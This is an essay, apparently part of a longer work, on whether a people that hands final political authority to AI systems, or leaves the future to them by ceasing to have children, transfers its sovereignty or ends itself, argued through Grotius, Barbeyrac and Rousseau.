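# Whether Succession by AI Transfers a People's Sovereignty or Ends the People

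## Two things that "handing over the future" can mean

AI succession is the idea that AI systems will, or should, take over from humans in deciding what happens in the world. This can happen in two ways. In a handoff, AI systems make most of the high-stakes decisions while humans live on. In a replacement, AI systems continue after humans have ceased to exist. People who argue about succession often shift between the two meanings, partly because both can be loosely described as humanity having "handed over the future". Political philosophers have long asked a similar question about a people, meaning a group of persons who form one political body over time. They ask whether a people that gives up the right to govern itself has acquired a new ruler or ceased to exist.

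Suppose the citizens of a republic of four million vote, after long debate, to give an AI system permanent final authority over their laws, courts, taxes and army, and to bar any later vote from undoing the decision. They still work, marry and have children. Their lives are much as before, except that the right to govern themselves, which they used to hold together, now belongs, or seems to belong, to the AI system.

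A neighbouring republic of the same size votes to have no more children. Nobody dies any sooner as a result. The citizens live out their lives in comfort and leave the land, the buildings and the archives to AI systems. For some decades they can still change their minds. Once the youngest are too old to have children, the outcome is fixed unless some medical advance makes it possible again, although a great many citizens are still alive. When the last one dies, perhaps a century after the vote, nobody holds the right to decide for this people any more.

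Assume for the moment that everybody in both republics agreed, though no real vote would be unanimous, and that nobody was tricked or forced. The question here is what a people may do with itself. An AI system that seized power would raise a separate question about what others may take from a people.

Two writers disagreed about a version of this long before AI existed. In *De Iure Belli ac Pacis* (On the Law of War and Peace, 1625), the Dutch lawyer and statesman Hugo Grotius held that a people may give itself entirely to a ruler and remain a people.

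Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had grown up with Grotius's book, replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself by making that promise. He never stopped thinking Grotius important, though he called him a dishonest child in another book.

### Lending, selling, dying

The terms are easier to learn from one person's affairs. Marta owns a house, so the right to decide who may live there belongs to her, which makes her the right-holder. If she lends the house to a friend for the summer, she waives her right to have it to herself, which means she keeps the right but doesn't insist on it for a while. If she hires an agent to choose tenants and collect the rent, she delegates, which means the agent exercises a power that she still holds and can take back. This stays true even if the agent makes every decision for thirty years and Marta never looks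 at the accounts.

When Marta sells her house, she alienates her right to it, which Rousseau defines as giving or selling it. The buyer now holds the right instead of Marta. Relinquishing a right is a little different because it needs no recipient. Suppose Marta also has a right to walk across a neighbour's field, and signs it away. She can never invoke that right again, and the neighbour no longer has to let her cross, but nobody has acquired a new right of way.

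The philosopher Joel Feinberg uses "alienating" more broadly, for both waiving and relinquishing a right, in a 1977 lecture on euthanasia (online in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024). Rousseau's narrower sense is more useful for peoples and machines, because using it means asking who now holds the right.

Next, Marta sells herself into slavery for life, for a sum that goes to her sister. Most people today would say that the contract is void, however freely she signed it. On that view, her right to govern her own life is inalienable, meaning that she cannot give it up even by free consent. Feinberg points out that writers on natural rights tended to use another term, "indefeasible", for a right that others cannot take from its holder, and that most of them denied that natural rights were indefeasible. They thought, for instance, that a murderer could forfeit the right to life, though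 nobody could give it away.

Marta still exists the day after the sale, whether or not the sale is valid. She has either lost a right she once had or, if the sale is void, still has the right and is wrongly being kept from using it by somebody.

Finally, Marta dies. If she had kept the house, it would pass to her heirs, which is a transfer like any other. Her right to decide where she goes and whom she marries passes to nobody, and she is not left to live without it. The right is extinguished, meaning that it has ended because its holder has.

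So the same death can pass on some rights and end others, which makes the phrase "leaving the world to AI" ambiguous. The childless republic can perhaps bequeath its land and libraries, if AI systems can own such things. But its right to decide for its people looks more like Marta's right to decide whom she marries, and that right seems impossible to inherit once the people is gone.

### People, population, state and government

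To apply any of this to a republic, we have to know what corresponds to Marta. There are several candidates, and people hardly distinguish between them in ordinary speech.

The population is the living human beings who make up a people at a given moment. It changes with every birth and death. The Dutch of 1625 and the Dutch of today have no members in common, yet most of us would call them one people. So a people can outlast any particular population. It is much less clear whether it could outlast every human population.

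A state is different from a people. Under Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a state should possess a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The list treats population and government as things a state has, not as the state itself, and it does not include a people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, a state's borders need not match those of a people and may include several peoples. Each of the two imaginary republics has only one people, but real cases would often be more complicated.

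The government runs the state's day-to-day affairs. Governments often fall while the people they governed continue to exist as a people. The English philosopher John Locke opened his chapter *Of the Dissolution of Government* by insisting that anyone who wants to speak clearly about the end of a government must first distinguish it from the end of the society. For Locke, a society is formed when each person agrees with the rest to act as one body, and it usually ends through foreign conquest.

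Separating the terms also allows for a loss in which nobody dies. Rousseau remarks in a discussion of war that it is sometimes possible to kill the State without killing a single one of its members. By "State" he means the public person that individuals create by uniting, not the government's ministries. He calls this body the State when it is passive and the Sovereign when it is active, and he calls its members collectively the people. Killing the State therefore means dissolving their union, which all of them may survive.

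In the republic under AI rule, the population is intact and the government has changed, but whether the people has survived is disputed. The childless republic ends with no population, whatever one concludes about its government and its people.

### What sovereignty is, and when it has only been lent

Sovereignty is the highest right to decide for a people, answerable to no higher human authority. Grotius's test was whether any other human will could void the holder's acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority, a right to command and to be obeyed, from coercive power, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Because sovereignty is a right, an AI system could run every ministry in the republic without being its sovereign, and a people under military occupation may keep a right it has no means of using.

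The word "human" in the definition leaves room for God above the sovereign, as early theorists did. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French writer who first treated the concept at length, held that natural and divine law bound a ruler whom no human law could judge. These theorists were not thinking of machines. An assembly that must obey an AI system does not keep its sovereignty just because the system is not human, so for this question an AI system has to count as a possible holder of the right.

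An authority can be supreme over some matters and not others. Member states of the European Union are sovereign in defence but not in many matters of trade and currency. A republic might likewise give an AI system the final say over its currency and keep the final say over war. It would then have handed over only part of its sovereignty, and much of what people loosely call AI rule would probably look like this.

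It also matters whether the people can take the power back. *Sovereignty* (Ford 1998) summarizes the traditional view that a sovereign's authority is absolute, indivisible and perpetual, "not merely delegated for a time". Critics have attacked all of these features, partly because real states often lack them. But the contrast with delegation still holds, and Rousseau relies on it heavily. He treats government as a commission, in which rulers are officials whose power the people can limit, change or take back whenever they like, so a people that appoints a king on those terms keeps its sovereignty.

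This is why the first republic's vote had to include the words "for ever". If the citizens could repeal the arrangement next spring, the AI system would be a very powerful official, like Marta's agent, however much work it did. The right of repeal might be of little use in practice if the citizens had forgotten how to govern or the AI system controlled the army. That would be a serious complaint about power, but the people would still hold the right and could assert it.

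### The exact question

Any act that hands the future to AI raises two questions: who then holds the right to decide for the people, and does that people still exist?

"After" has to refer to a particular date. The day after its vote, the childless republic is as sovereign as before and could repeal the decision immediately. The answer changes only later, perhaps when the last citizen dies, or somewhat earlier, when so few remain that it is hard to call them a political body.

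There is reason to doubt both of the obvious answers, which are that the AI-ruled republic has given its right away and that the childless one has extinguished its right by ending the people who held it. Grotius's view supports the first answer, with the AI system in the place of the king, because the people still exists and something else holds its right. If Rousseau was correct, the four million who went to work the next morning were no longer a people but separate persons with a common master. Their republic had lost its people, as the childless one eventually did, but without any deaths.

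One could object that the people of the childless republic does not end, because AI systems that have learned its language, keep its laws and remember its dead are its next generation. A people already survives the replacement of all its members, so on this view it should not matter what the new members are made of. If so, nobody extinguished the people, and it continues with no human beings in it. This bold claim depends on what makes a people the same people over time, which we cannot learn from the vote or from how well the AI systems behave.

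The answer affects what anyone can do about a mistake. Whether AI rule goes badly or well, the citizens' grandchildren may want a say. If the grant was void, they are asking for what was always theirs, but if it was valid, they need some further ground, perhaps that the AI system broke a condition of the grant or that they never consented to it. Either way, there are people alive who can make the case and to whom the right could return.

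Rousseau writes that when the social compact is violated, each person regains his original rights and natural liberty. So even on his account, the survivors could claim these rights and found a people again, though it might not be the same people as before.

In the childless republic, a citizen who wanted children after all might well have a grievance and could press it while alive, but after the last citizen dies, no one is left to do so. Grotius, in his chapter *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, discusses the nearest political parallel, a sovereign who dies without a will or relations. His right returns to the nation, which still exists after his death. When a people dies out, there is no further holder to whom its right can return. Foreigners might one day settle the empty land, but they would not be returning it to anyone.

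People draw opposite moral conclusions from this. Some find ending oneself less objectionable than enslaving oneself, because nobody is left enslaved, while others find it worse, because no later generation can put it right. That nobody is left to make a claim does not settle the disagreement. But an objection based on what the survivors would suffer, or could demand back, requires survivors, so anyone who raises it against both republics must explain who the survivors are in the second.

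## Can a people give itself a master? Grotius and Rousseau

Grotius came to the question while writing about war. He held that only a sovereign may wage a public war, so he had to say what sovereignty is and who has it. Some writers of his day answered that it always belongs to the people, who may therefore restrain or punish a king whenever he abuses his power. Grotius thought this opinion had already done great harm. Because it allowed no exceptions, he could refute it with one case of a people that had validly given its sovereignty away, without showing that kings rule well or that any people ought to want a king.

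### From one man to a people

His argument has three steps:

1. Any man may make himself a slave to whomever he pleases.
2. A people that is at its own disposal, with no master already, is in the same position as such a man.
3. So a people may deliver itself up to one or more persons and transfer to them the right of governing it, without keeping any share of that right.

Grotius appeals to Hebrew and Roman law to support his claim about a single man. Exodus allows a servant who is due for release to bind himself to his master for life instead. The Roman rule enslaved a man who took part in his own sale to get a share of the price, which looks more like a punishment for fraud than permission to sell oneself. Grotius also cited Diogenes the Cynic in a marginal note, but Jean Barbeyrac, the French jurist who translated and annotated Grotius in the early eighteenth century, pointed out that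 pirates had captured Diogenes and sold him. At best, such cases show what some societies once recognised. Anyone who thinks Marta's sale of herself was void will reject Grotius's first step.

Grotius could still be right that a people can give itself a master, even if no person can sell herself into slavery. Shareholders can vote to sell their whole company, although none of them can sell herself, and a people might likewise have a power over its government that no person has over her own life. But Grotius would then need another argument for that power, and he offers only a little support for one.

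Grotius gives no separate proof that a people is like a man. He asks why a people should not be free to do what a man may do, which leaves his opponent to find the difference. He then adds a milder comparison: a people may choose its form of government, just as each person may choose among many ways of living, some better than others. A ruler's right therefore depends on what the people who conferred it intended, not on which constitution philosophers prefer.

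A people may grant a ruler full or limited power. Grotius accepts clauses under which a king loses his crown if he does some named thing, and clauses that let subjects resist him in certain cases. The AI system in the first republic would have only the right that the wording of the vote gave it.

Grotius's main reasons why a people might give itself a master are that it may be on the brink of ruin with no other way to save itself, or so destitute that it cannot otherwise survive. Capua gave itself to Rome under this kind of pressure. Grotius also mentions settlers whom a landowner admits only if they accept his rule, and the Cappadocians, who said they could not live without a king when the Romans offered them freedom. A people may also have seen others live happily under absolute rule, or may find its own politics broken beyond repair, as many Romans did in the time of Augustus. Grotius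 repeats Aristotle's remark that some men are slaves by nature, which hardly anyone would now defend, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Grotius's examples differ more than he admits. The Cappadocians had a choice and stated their preference. A starving people has good reason to bargain but does so with very little freedom. Grotius does not think that such pressure invalidates the grant, and he even holds that victory in a lawful war can give the winner a right to rule. The imaginary republic voted after long debate and under no threat, so it supports his view better than most of his own examples do.

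Opponents point to the harm absolute rulers do. Grotius answers that nobody can devise a form of government without inconveniences and dangers, so a people must accept the bad with the good or refuse both. He adds that even the most democratic republics shut the very poor, foreigners, women and the young out of their councils, so many people have always lived under a power they had no share in. A modern reader will probably see this as a criticism of those republics.

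Grotius's answer about inconvenience works well enough against the objection that absolute rule is dangerous and therefore unlawful, since elected assemblies have also ruined countries. It is weaker against the objection that the transfer is permanent. A people that has given away its sovereignty can no longer repeal a disastrous law and must hope that its ruler will. Grotius accepts this because he fears that if king and people could each judge the same act, depending on whether it was good or bad, nobody would know who had final authority.

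Grotius also answers the objection that we should never presume a people meant to give up everything. He grants that this may be right where the evidence is doubtful, but says the question is what a people may lawfully do. The republic's vote was explicit, so its intent does not have to be presumed.

### What the ruler gets

Even if the grant is valid, Grotius still has to explain how a people that has kept no share of its sovereignty remains a people. He begins by comparing sovereignty to sight, which we attribute both to the body and to the eye. He calls the body the "common" subject of sight and the eye its "proper" subject. In the same way, the state is the common subject of sovereignty, and the proper subject is whichever person or group holds it under the nation's laws and customs. By "state" he means a complete society of human beings, which is closer to "people" than to "government".

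In this analogy, a transfer of sovereignty replaces the eye but leaves the body alive. A king now holds the sovereignty that an assembly used to exercise, but it is still the sovereignty of the same society.

Grotius holds that several peoples may share one king and each remain a complete society. But a nation that falls under another people, as Rome's provinces did, is no longer a state and becomes a minor member of a larger one. On Grotius's distinction, several republics could have an AI system as their common head and each survive. But if AI systems formed a society of their own, with the human republics as its provinces, even Grotius would have to say that those republics had stopped being states.

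Some scholars objected to Grotius that free people are not goods to trade. He replies that personal liberty, which a person has if she has no master, is different from civil liberty, which a people has if it has no king. Someone who alienates a people transfers "the perpetual Right of governing them, as they are a People", not the human beings themselves. Grotius compares this to a Roman patron, who kept certain rights over a slave he had freed and could assign them to one of his children without making the freedman anybody's property. Barbeyrac explains that if a king sells his crown, each subject is as free as before and merely has a different sovereign.

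So Grotius's transfer does not make slaves of the four million. What they lose is something they only ever had together.

Grotius began with a man who gives up his personal liberty, yet he now insists that the members of a people keep theirs. He can reconcile the two by saying that the people loses its liberty as a body, as the slave does, while its members remain free. But a man who becomes a slave goes on breathing, eating and thinking, and we have no doubt that he is the same man. A body of four million citizens has no such signs of life of its own, so Grotius assumes that it survives the loss of its liberty as the man does.

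Grotius also distinguishes the right to rule from how a ruler holds it. He thinks most kings have a usufruct, the Roman-law right to use a thing and take its fruits but not to sell it. If a people set up its monarchy by full and free consent, he does not presume that it meant to let the king sell or give away the crown. An attempted sale is void, and the people may resist a king who tries to carry one out. Kings own their crowns outright only in special cases, such as after a conquest or when a people has submitted unconditionally to avoid something worse.

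The first republic's AI system would therefore rule permanently but could not hand its authority to another system of its choosing, unless the people had voted to allow it. A desperate republic that surrendered without conditions would get harsher terms. This seems unfair, because the people with the least freedom to choose would lose the most. Barbeyrac rejected this part of the theory. He argued that a ruler may not alienate the crown without the people's clear consent, however the ruler acquired it.

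Historians disagree about how much Grotius thinks a people keeps when it submits to a king. Annabel Brett, in *The subject of sovereignty*, reports Daniel Lee's view that a people under a king who does not own his kingdom stays free, and in that sense still has a kind of popular sovereignty. This is hard to reconcile with Grotius's remark that civil liberty excludes monarchy and every other sovereignty properly so called. Brett thinks Grotius was very clearly not a theorist of popular sovereignty. On her reading, anyone or anything capable of exercising sovereignty may do so, from inside or outside the commonwealth, provided it has been legitimately instituted. She compares this with international bodies that take over the protection of a people whose own rulers have failed it, though her wording would also cover a machine.

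### What Barbeyrac thought a people always keeps

Barbeyrac agrees with Grotius that a people with a real king no longer has the sovereign power, because it would be a contradiction to give someone a power and also keep it ourselves. But he denies that the people has given up every claim to get it back. He says the grant sometimes includes such a claim expressly, and otherwise always includes it tacitly. The tacit claim takes effect when the ruler abuses the power in a way directly and remarkably contrary to the purpose for which the people gave it. Ordinary faults are not enough, because the people knew it was appointing a fallible human being. In practice, peoples forgive many injustices before they think of recovering their liberty.

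By Grotius's own test the king is still sovereign, because the people cannot cancel his decisions one by one. They can only end his rule, and only in an extreme case. In the same way, if Marta sells her house on the condition that it returns to her if the buyer sets fire to it, she is not the owner until that happens. Barbeyrac makes a similar point about rule for a fixed term when he says that a man who sells his liberty for a few years is as much a slave during those years as one who has taken a master for life.

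The transfer still takes place, but it is no longer unconditional. Barbeyrac says that the tacit claim is always there, so it is hard to see how any wording could remove it. Elsewhere he connects the people's right to judge its king with the duty of nations, like individuals, to preserve themselves. The words "for ever" in the republic's vote would hold only until the AI system began to act plainly against the purpose of the grant.

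Grotius was closer to this than his argument about slavery suggests. He doubted that the founders of any society would have agreed to die rather than ever take up arms against their rulers. He also accepted that a king who sets out to destroy his whole people loses his kingdom, because nobody can intend both to govern a people and to destroy it. But he thought a king ruling a single nation would have to be out of his mind to try. Barbeyrac thought it enough that the king's actions clearly tended toward destroying the people, who did not have to wait until it was too late. Grotius treated such a king as having in effect resigned, while Barbeyrac held that the people took back what it had lent on a condition.

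A right to take power back must belong to someone, and here only the people could hold it. Barbeyrac's amendment therefore commits him even more firmly than Grotius to the view that a people outlives the transfer. But the amendment gives a people little recourse against a ruler who behaves well. If the AI system governed competently and kindly, the citizens' grandchildren could not appeal to the tacit claim merely because they wanted to govern themselves.

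### What does the people get for it?

Rousseau says that Grotius, a refugee in France, robbed peoples of their rights to please Louis XIII, and that Barbeyrac, who dedicated his translation of Grotius to George I, had to be evasive to avoid making William III a usurper. Neither charge shows that the man's arguments are wrong. It is also not quite fair to treat the two as allies, since Barbeyrac's note corrects Grotius on exactly the point that Rousseau cared about.

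Rousseau's first argument against the transfer, in his chapter *Slavery*, is that a people gets nothing in return. A man who becomes a slave at least sells himself for his keep, but a people doesn't get even that, because subjects feed their king. If the supposed return is peace at home, Rousseau asks what subjects gain when the king's wars, greed and ministers harm them more than their own quarrels would have done. He adds that peace alone is not enough, since dungeons are peaceful too, and the Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave lived quietly while they waited to be eaten.

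If the people gets nothing in return, it has given itself away. Rousseau calls such a gift absurd and says it is null because whoever makes it must be out of his mind. He argues that a whole people who did this would be a people of madmen, and that madness creates no right.

Grotius had already answered the question of what a people gets in return for accepting a master. A people on the brink of ruin gets its survival, and a people in want gets food. Rousseau can reply that kings seldom provide these things, and he may well have been right about the kings of his day. That reply would not apply to an AI system that ran the farms and hospitals better than the citizens ever had, because it would be giving them something and would not need to live off their labour as a court does. Rousseau's argument about the exchange is a reason for a people to examine the bargain closely, but it does not show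 that no bargain could be good enough.

The argument about madness has a different fault. Sane people make large gifts, and some take lifelong vows of obedience. If Rousseau infers madness from the citizens' decision itself, no amount of debate could count as evidence that they were sane, and he has assumed that nobody could reasonably make that decision. The argument has some force as a warning against believing too readily that a people meant to give itself away, but Grotius set aside this kind of objection when he said that he was not asking what we may presume.

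Rousseau also misunderstands Grotius. He asks whether subjects give their persons on condition that the king takes their goods as well, but Grotius had said that they give neither, since only the right to govern them passes to the king. In the same chapter, Rousseau argues that a contract with an absolute master is empty, that liberty is part of being human, and that no parent can give away their children. These arguments do not depend on what the people gets in return, and neither does his most direct argument against Grotius, which comes later.

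### A gift that destroys the giver

Grotius says that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau observes that it must then already be a people, because the gift is a civil act and requires public deliberation. One man could enslave any number of scattered individuals one after another, and they would still be only a master and his slaves. So before we ask how a people gives itself to a king, we should ask what made it a people.

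Rousseau's own answer is an agreement by which each person submits to the direction of the "general will", the will that citizens have as members of one body. It aims at the interest they share and can differ from the sum of their private wants. For example, every citizen of a town might privately want to be excused from taxes and yet, as a citizen, want the town to have a water supply and a fair way of paying for it.

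In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, Rousseau defines sovereignty as the exercise of this general will. He argues that a people can give someone else power to act for it, but cannot give him its will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will also want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot sensibly bind itself for the future and does not have to consent to something bad for the one whose will it is. A people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself by that promise, because it stops willing in common, which is what made it a people. Once it has a master, there is no longer a sovereign, and the political body has ceased to exist.

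This is a stronger claim than that a people ought not to give itself away, or that the law should refuse to recognise the gift. On Rousseau's view in this chapter, the first republic's citizens extinguish their sovereignty by trying to alienate it. The AI system acquires nothing, and no people remains to keep the right. This differs from Grotius's view, on which the grant is valid, and from the view that the grant is void, like Marta's sale of herself, and the people still holds its right.

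Rousseau argues in his chapter on the sovereign that a political body can never bind itself to do anything that undoes the agreement that formed it, such as submitting to another sovereign, because it owes its existence to that agreement. Breaking the agreement would annihilate the body, and "that which is itself nothing can create nothing". On this view, a people cannot give itself to a master, because it would cease to exist in the attempt.

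Rousseau's claims about a people that promises to obey a master seem to conflict. In the chapter on slavery he says the act is null, which should leave the people as sovereign as before, yet he also says the promise dissolves the people. I think he is best read as saying that the act fails to transfer sovereignty but does dissolve the people. Similarly, if two dancers sign a contract to hand over their partnership to a stranger and then never dance together again, the stranger gains nothing, but the partnership is over. If this is right, a people ends because its members actually stop deciding together, and the wording of their promise matters much less. A people that voted to obey for ever but went on holding assemblies as usual would have made a foolish promise, but it would still be a people.

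Rousseau thinks a people may end itself. If all the citizens met and agreed to break the social contract, he writes, nobody could doubt that they had broken it legitimately. The citizens of the first republic, who are unanimous, could therefore rightfully dissolve their union. But they could not make the AI system their sovereign, by the same vote or any other. The system might be able to force them to obey, but they would have no obligation to do so.

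### Can a will bind itself for tomorrow?

The claim about the future looks like the weakest step, because people bind themselves for the future all the time. If Marta promises on Monday to drive her neighbour to hospital on Friday, she has to go even if she would rather stay in bed when Friday comes. A promise is meant to create an obligation that holds whatever she turns out to want. It doesn't predict or cause what she will want.

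Grotius says that some powers depend at every moment on the will of those who conferred them but others do not, so a people may be free to confer a power without being free to take it back. He compares this to a woman who chooses a husband and must then always obey him. That view of marriage is outdated, but many ordinary gifts are also irrevocable. Brett describes a distinction that could support Grotius's claim. The theologians he read contrasted natural things, which happen of necessity, as ice melts in the sun, with moral things, such as obligations, rights and offices, which human beings create by free will. In Brett's example, a tenant freely takes on a lease, and the obligation to pay rent then stands, even though she remains naturally able not to pay. A ruler's right to command could likewise be a moral thing that the people's will created and that does not vanish when the people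 changes its mind.

Rousseau also accepts that promises bind. He says that a state may make commitments to outsiders and that citizens must obey laws they voted against. So we should look for a narrower claim behind his view that a people cannot give itself a master.

Rousseau may be thinking of promises to oneself. A person who promises herself to give up sugar can release herself whenever she likes. Rousseau holds that the sovereign people is in the same position towards its own laws, and that no law can bind the people as a whole, not even the social contract. On this view, the clause in the republic's vote that barred any later repeal would not bind the people if it were merely a law they had made for themselves. But the argument does not cover a promise to somebody else. Grotius's king is a second party, and so is an AI system, if it is possible to make a promise to one.

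Perhaps the promise is instead too open. Unlike Marta's promise to drive her neighbour to hospital, a promise to want whatever another person wants tomorrow has no definite content. But people also make open promises, as when recruits enlist without knowing what orders they will get. We accept this because an officer may order only certain things and because the recruit still decides things for herself in her life outside the army.

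I think Rousseau's argument rests on his account of what a people is. He is talking about a people that promises *simply* to obey, on everything and for good. A person who did this would still exist afterwards, with her own thoughts and her own body, however badly she had treated herself. But a people that did it would have no common business left to decide, and if deciding things in common is what makes it one people, it would no longer be a people. On this reading, the claim about future wills is a poor general account of promising, but Rousseau's conclusion does not depend on it.

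The argument has one more premise, that no single ruler's will can stay in agreement with the general will. Rousseau says that a private will leans towards partiality, and that even if the two always agreed, it would be by chance rather than by design, so the people could have no guarantee of it. An AI system built to track the citizens' common interest would be an attempt to produce such agreement by design. Even if the attempt succeeded, Rousseau could still appeal to his view that a will is either the same will or a different one. The system could always correctly predict what four million people would have decided together without their having decided anything.

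### What a people may hand over

Rousseau lets a people delegate a good deal. He compares political action to walking towards something, which requires both the will to go there and feet that can carry me. The people must make the laws itself, but it can and should let others carry them out. This includes declaring war and making peace, which Rousseau doesn't consider acts of sovereignty because they only apply the law to a particular case. On his view, a people could let an AI system run its ministries, command its army and decide when to fight, and still be sovereign.

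Rousseau says that even the commands of rulers can pass for the general will if the people is free to oppose them and does not, since we may then take universal silence for consent. He applies the same idea to old laws, which the people confirms every day by not repealing them when it could.

A people's silence shows support only if they are free to object. Rousseau knew that a government can forbid people to meet and then cite their silence as support. The decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates elected for a single year, stayed on for a second and tried to make their power permanent by stopping the popular assemblies. To guard against this, Rousseau wants assemblies on fixed dates that no government can cancel. Each would begin with two votes, one on whether the sovereign wishes to keep the present form of government and one on whether the people wish to leave the government in the hands of those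 who now run it.

If the first republic removed its ban on later votes and asked its citizens Rousseau's two questions every year, they could vote to keep the AI system each time for a century and still be a people. Neighbours who kept the ban would not be a people, even if the two countries looked the same to an observer.

Some will find that hard to believe, and Rousseau's own standard is even stricter. He says that any law the people has not ratified in person is void, which is hard to reconcile with his willingness to treat silence as consent. Perhaps silence can keep an old law or a ruler's command in force, while a new law needs a vote. He concludes that the English are free only while they are electing members of parliament, and that a people which lets others represent it no longer exists. If so, hardly any modern democracy contains a people, and an AI-ruled republic would have lost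 nothing that its neighbours still had. Anyone who is sure that the British or the Dutch are peoples today has reason to think Rousseau's standard is too strict.

Rousseau could keep his main point with a weaker test, which would require only that the people can take back the power to make its laws. Existing democracies would pass because voters can dismiss their elected parliaments, and the first republic would still fail. But this version gives up the claim that will cannot be represented, and its defender would have to explain why losing the power of recall ends a people instead of merely leaving it badly governed.

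### How Grotius might answer

Grotius could reply that the people transfers a right to have someone else's decisions count as the state's, and that he never proposed to transfer a will. A guardian decides for a child without acquiring the child's will, and Grotius himself uses guardianship to show that a power held for the benefit of those subject to it can still be a power over them. Rousseau would say that a child exists with or without a guardian, and that a court above the guardian can remove him. Grotius admits the second point, saying that a state must have a last resort somewhere, with no judge above it but God.

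Grotius could also use Rousseau's premise about deliberation, since both men accept that a people must exist before it can give itself to a king. Rousseau adds that a people lives by exercising its general will and dies when it stops. Grotius can reply that the agreement which made the people one society is still in force. The citizens still share laws and courts, they still owe each other duties that they do not owe to foreigners, and they are all subject to the same ruler because they belong to the same body. They have changed only who decides. On this view, the ruler is one part of the society, as the eye is one part of the body, so changing the ruler does not end the society.

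Grotius's best evidence is what happens after a royal family that ruled several peoples dies out. The power to rule goes back to each people separately, which Grotius calls a certain proof that each had remained a complete society. This carries some weight as a description of what lawyers and nations have usually done, since they seem to have had no trouble finding the people again. But it cannot settle the matter, because someone who thought the old people had dissolved would say that the former subjects had just formed a new one on the same land. Rousseau likewise says that when a master dies, his empire is left scattered and without unity, like an oak that fire has turned into a heap of ashes.

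## What keeps a people in existence, and what ends it

Grotius says that a people regains its sovereignty when its royal family dies out, while Rousseau says that only scattered individuals are left. To judge between them, we need to know what makes a people today the same people as a century ago. Grotius answers this in his chapter *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*. Peoples hold rights, and a right can end because its holder does, so to explain when rights end he had to say when a people ends.

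### The river and its name

The Greek orator Isocrates said that states are immortal. Grotius takes this to mean that they can be, because a people loses its members one at a time and others take their places. A river likewise stays the same river while its water is continually replaced.

The river also keeps its name, but Grotius doesn't think a name is enough. Something has to hold the parts together, and he borrows several ancient words for it, including "spirit". In a people, this spirit is the full sharing of civil life, from which sovereignty comes. He seems to mean that the members live under the same laws, go to the same courts and can act together as one body. He also calls the spirit the people's form and the members the people's body.

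Anyone with a claim against a people needs to know whether it is still the same people. Plutarch, whom Grotius cites as an authority here, appealed to a city's continuing identity to explain how the gods could fairly punish it long after the crime. Grotius applies the same idea to ordinary debts, saying that if a free people borrows money and then puts a king over itself, it still owes the money.

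Grotius's best example is a Roman called Piso. According to Tacitus, Piso refused to call the Athenians of his day Athenians, saying that disasters had wiped out the real ones and left a mixture of the dregs of all nations. Yet Piso also blamed these same people for Athens's failures against Macedon more than three centuries before. Grotius thinks newcomers may lower a people's dignity but don't make it another people, though he had only human newcomers in mind.

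A change of government doesn't end a people either. The Romans were one people under kings, consuls and emperors. Aristotle had suggested otherwise, comparing a state that changes its constitution to a tune that moves into another mode. Grotius answers that one thing can have several forms. A legion has a chain of command and an order of battle, and it can change its order of battle without becoming another legion. Likewise, a people can change its government while its members go on sharing a common civil life.

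Grotius holds that even the most absolute king's authority is also in the people, provided that he rules as head of that people and not of another. Nobody else may therefore claim that authority if the royal line dies out. Grotius writes that the goods of a man who dies without a will or heirs go to whoever takes them first, but any peoples he ruled become independent, because nobody can acquire a people in that way unless it gives up its liberty voluntarily (*Hugo Grotius on the Law of War and Peace*, modern translation, 2012).

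Grotius adds that a king takes over his people's seat in any council of several states. He cites Philip of Macedon, who took the place of the Phocians in the Amphictyonic council, a league of Greek peoples that looked after the shrine at Delphi. The example fits poorly, because Philip was hardly the Phocians' head. He had just defeated them, and the council gave him their votes after expelling them for plundering the shrine. So it can be difficult to tell which people a ruler heads, even when we know exactly what power he has.

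### Losing the members and losing the form

A people can end because its members die. Grotius mentions Atlantis, towns destroyed by earthquakes, and fifty-three peoples of ancient Latium that, according to Pliny, had vanished without trace. He also mentions two peoples that destroyed themselves. The Sidonians of Phoenicia burned themselves in their houses when a Persian army took their city in the fourth century BC, and many people in Saguntum, in Spain, did much the same when Hannibal took that city in 219 BC. For Grotius's purpose it is enough that the holder of the people's rights no longer existed, and he does not ask here whether either people had a right to destroy itself.

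Saguntum and Sidon both had survivors. Rome retook Saguntum within a few years and returned it to those of its people who were left, and Sidon was a working city again when Alexander reached it. Grotius holds that if too few survive to make a people, they keep what it owned, such as a library, as private property, but they keep nothing that belongs to a people as a people, such as the right to declare war.

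Grotius doesn't say how few is too few. He applies the same rule to corporations, although the Roman jurist Ulpian had let the last member of a corporation sue in its name. Ulpian's rule suits a corporation better than a people, because one person can look after a common fund but can't share a civil life alone. In the childless republic, then, the right to decide for the people would end some time before the last death, though nobody could say exactly when.

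A people can also lose its form while its members live on. Plague or civil strife may lead the citizens to break up their society, or a war may scatter them so that they cannot meet. A conqueror may sell them into slavery, as Philip did to the Olynthians and Alexander to the Thebans. Or the citizens may keep their personal liberty but lose their political power. Grotius's examples of this are Capua, Rome's provinces, and cities that an emperor placed under a neighbour, as Severus did with Byzantium and Perinthus.

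A people survives emigration if it keeps its form on the way. Brett (2016), in *The space of politics and the space of war*, explains that Grotius does not tie a people to any particular place. Authority over persons can be enough without territory, as with a company of men, women and children looking for a new home. City walls matter even less. When Sparta wanted to keep the Messenians out of a Greek peace because their walls were down, the other allies overruled Sparta.

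According to Grotius, a people also survives union with another people. Each shares its rights with the other and loses none of them. He cites the Sabines and the Albans, who became one state with the Romans. Alba is a surprising example, because in Roman tradition Rome conquered and razed the city. In another chapter, *On Empire Over the Conquered*, Grotius uses the taking of Alba to show that a conqueror acquires the rights of the conquered.

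Perhaps he could defend both uses. The Albans lost a war, but Rome then made them citizens and took their leading families into its senate. If so, we cannot tell what became of a people from how it came under another's power.

### Capua in 343 and 211 BC

Grotius argues that a people may give its sovereignty away, using as his model the surrender of Capua, the chief city of Campania, to Rome in 343 BC. He also uses Rome's treatment of the city in 211 BC as his model for how a people loses its form. Both accounts come from Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), better known in English as *The History of Rome*.

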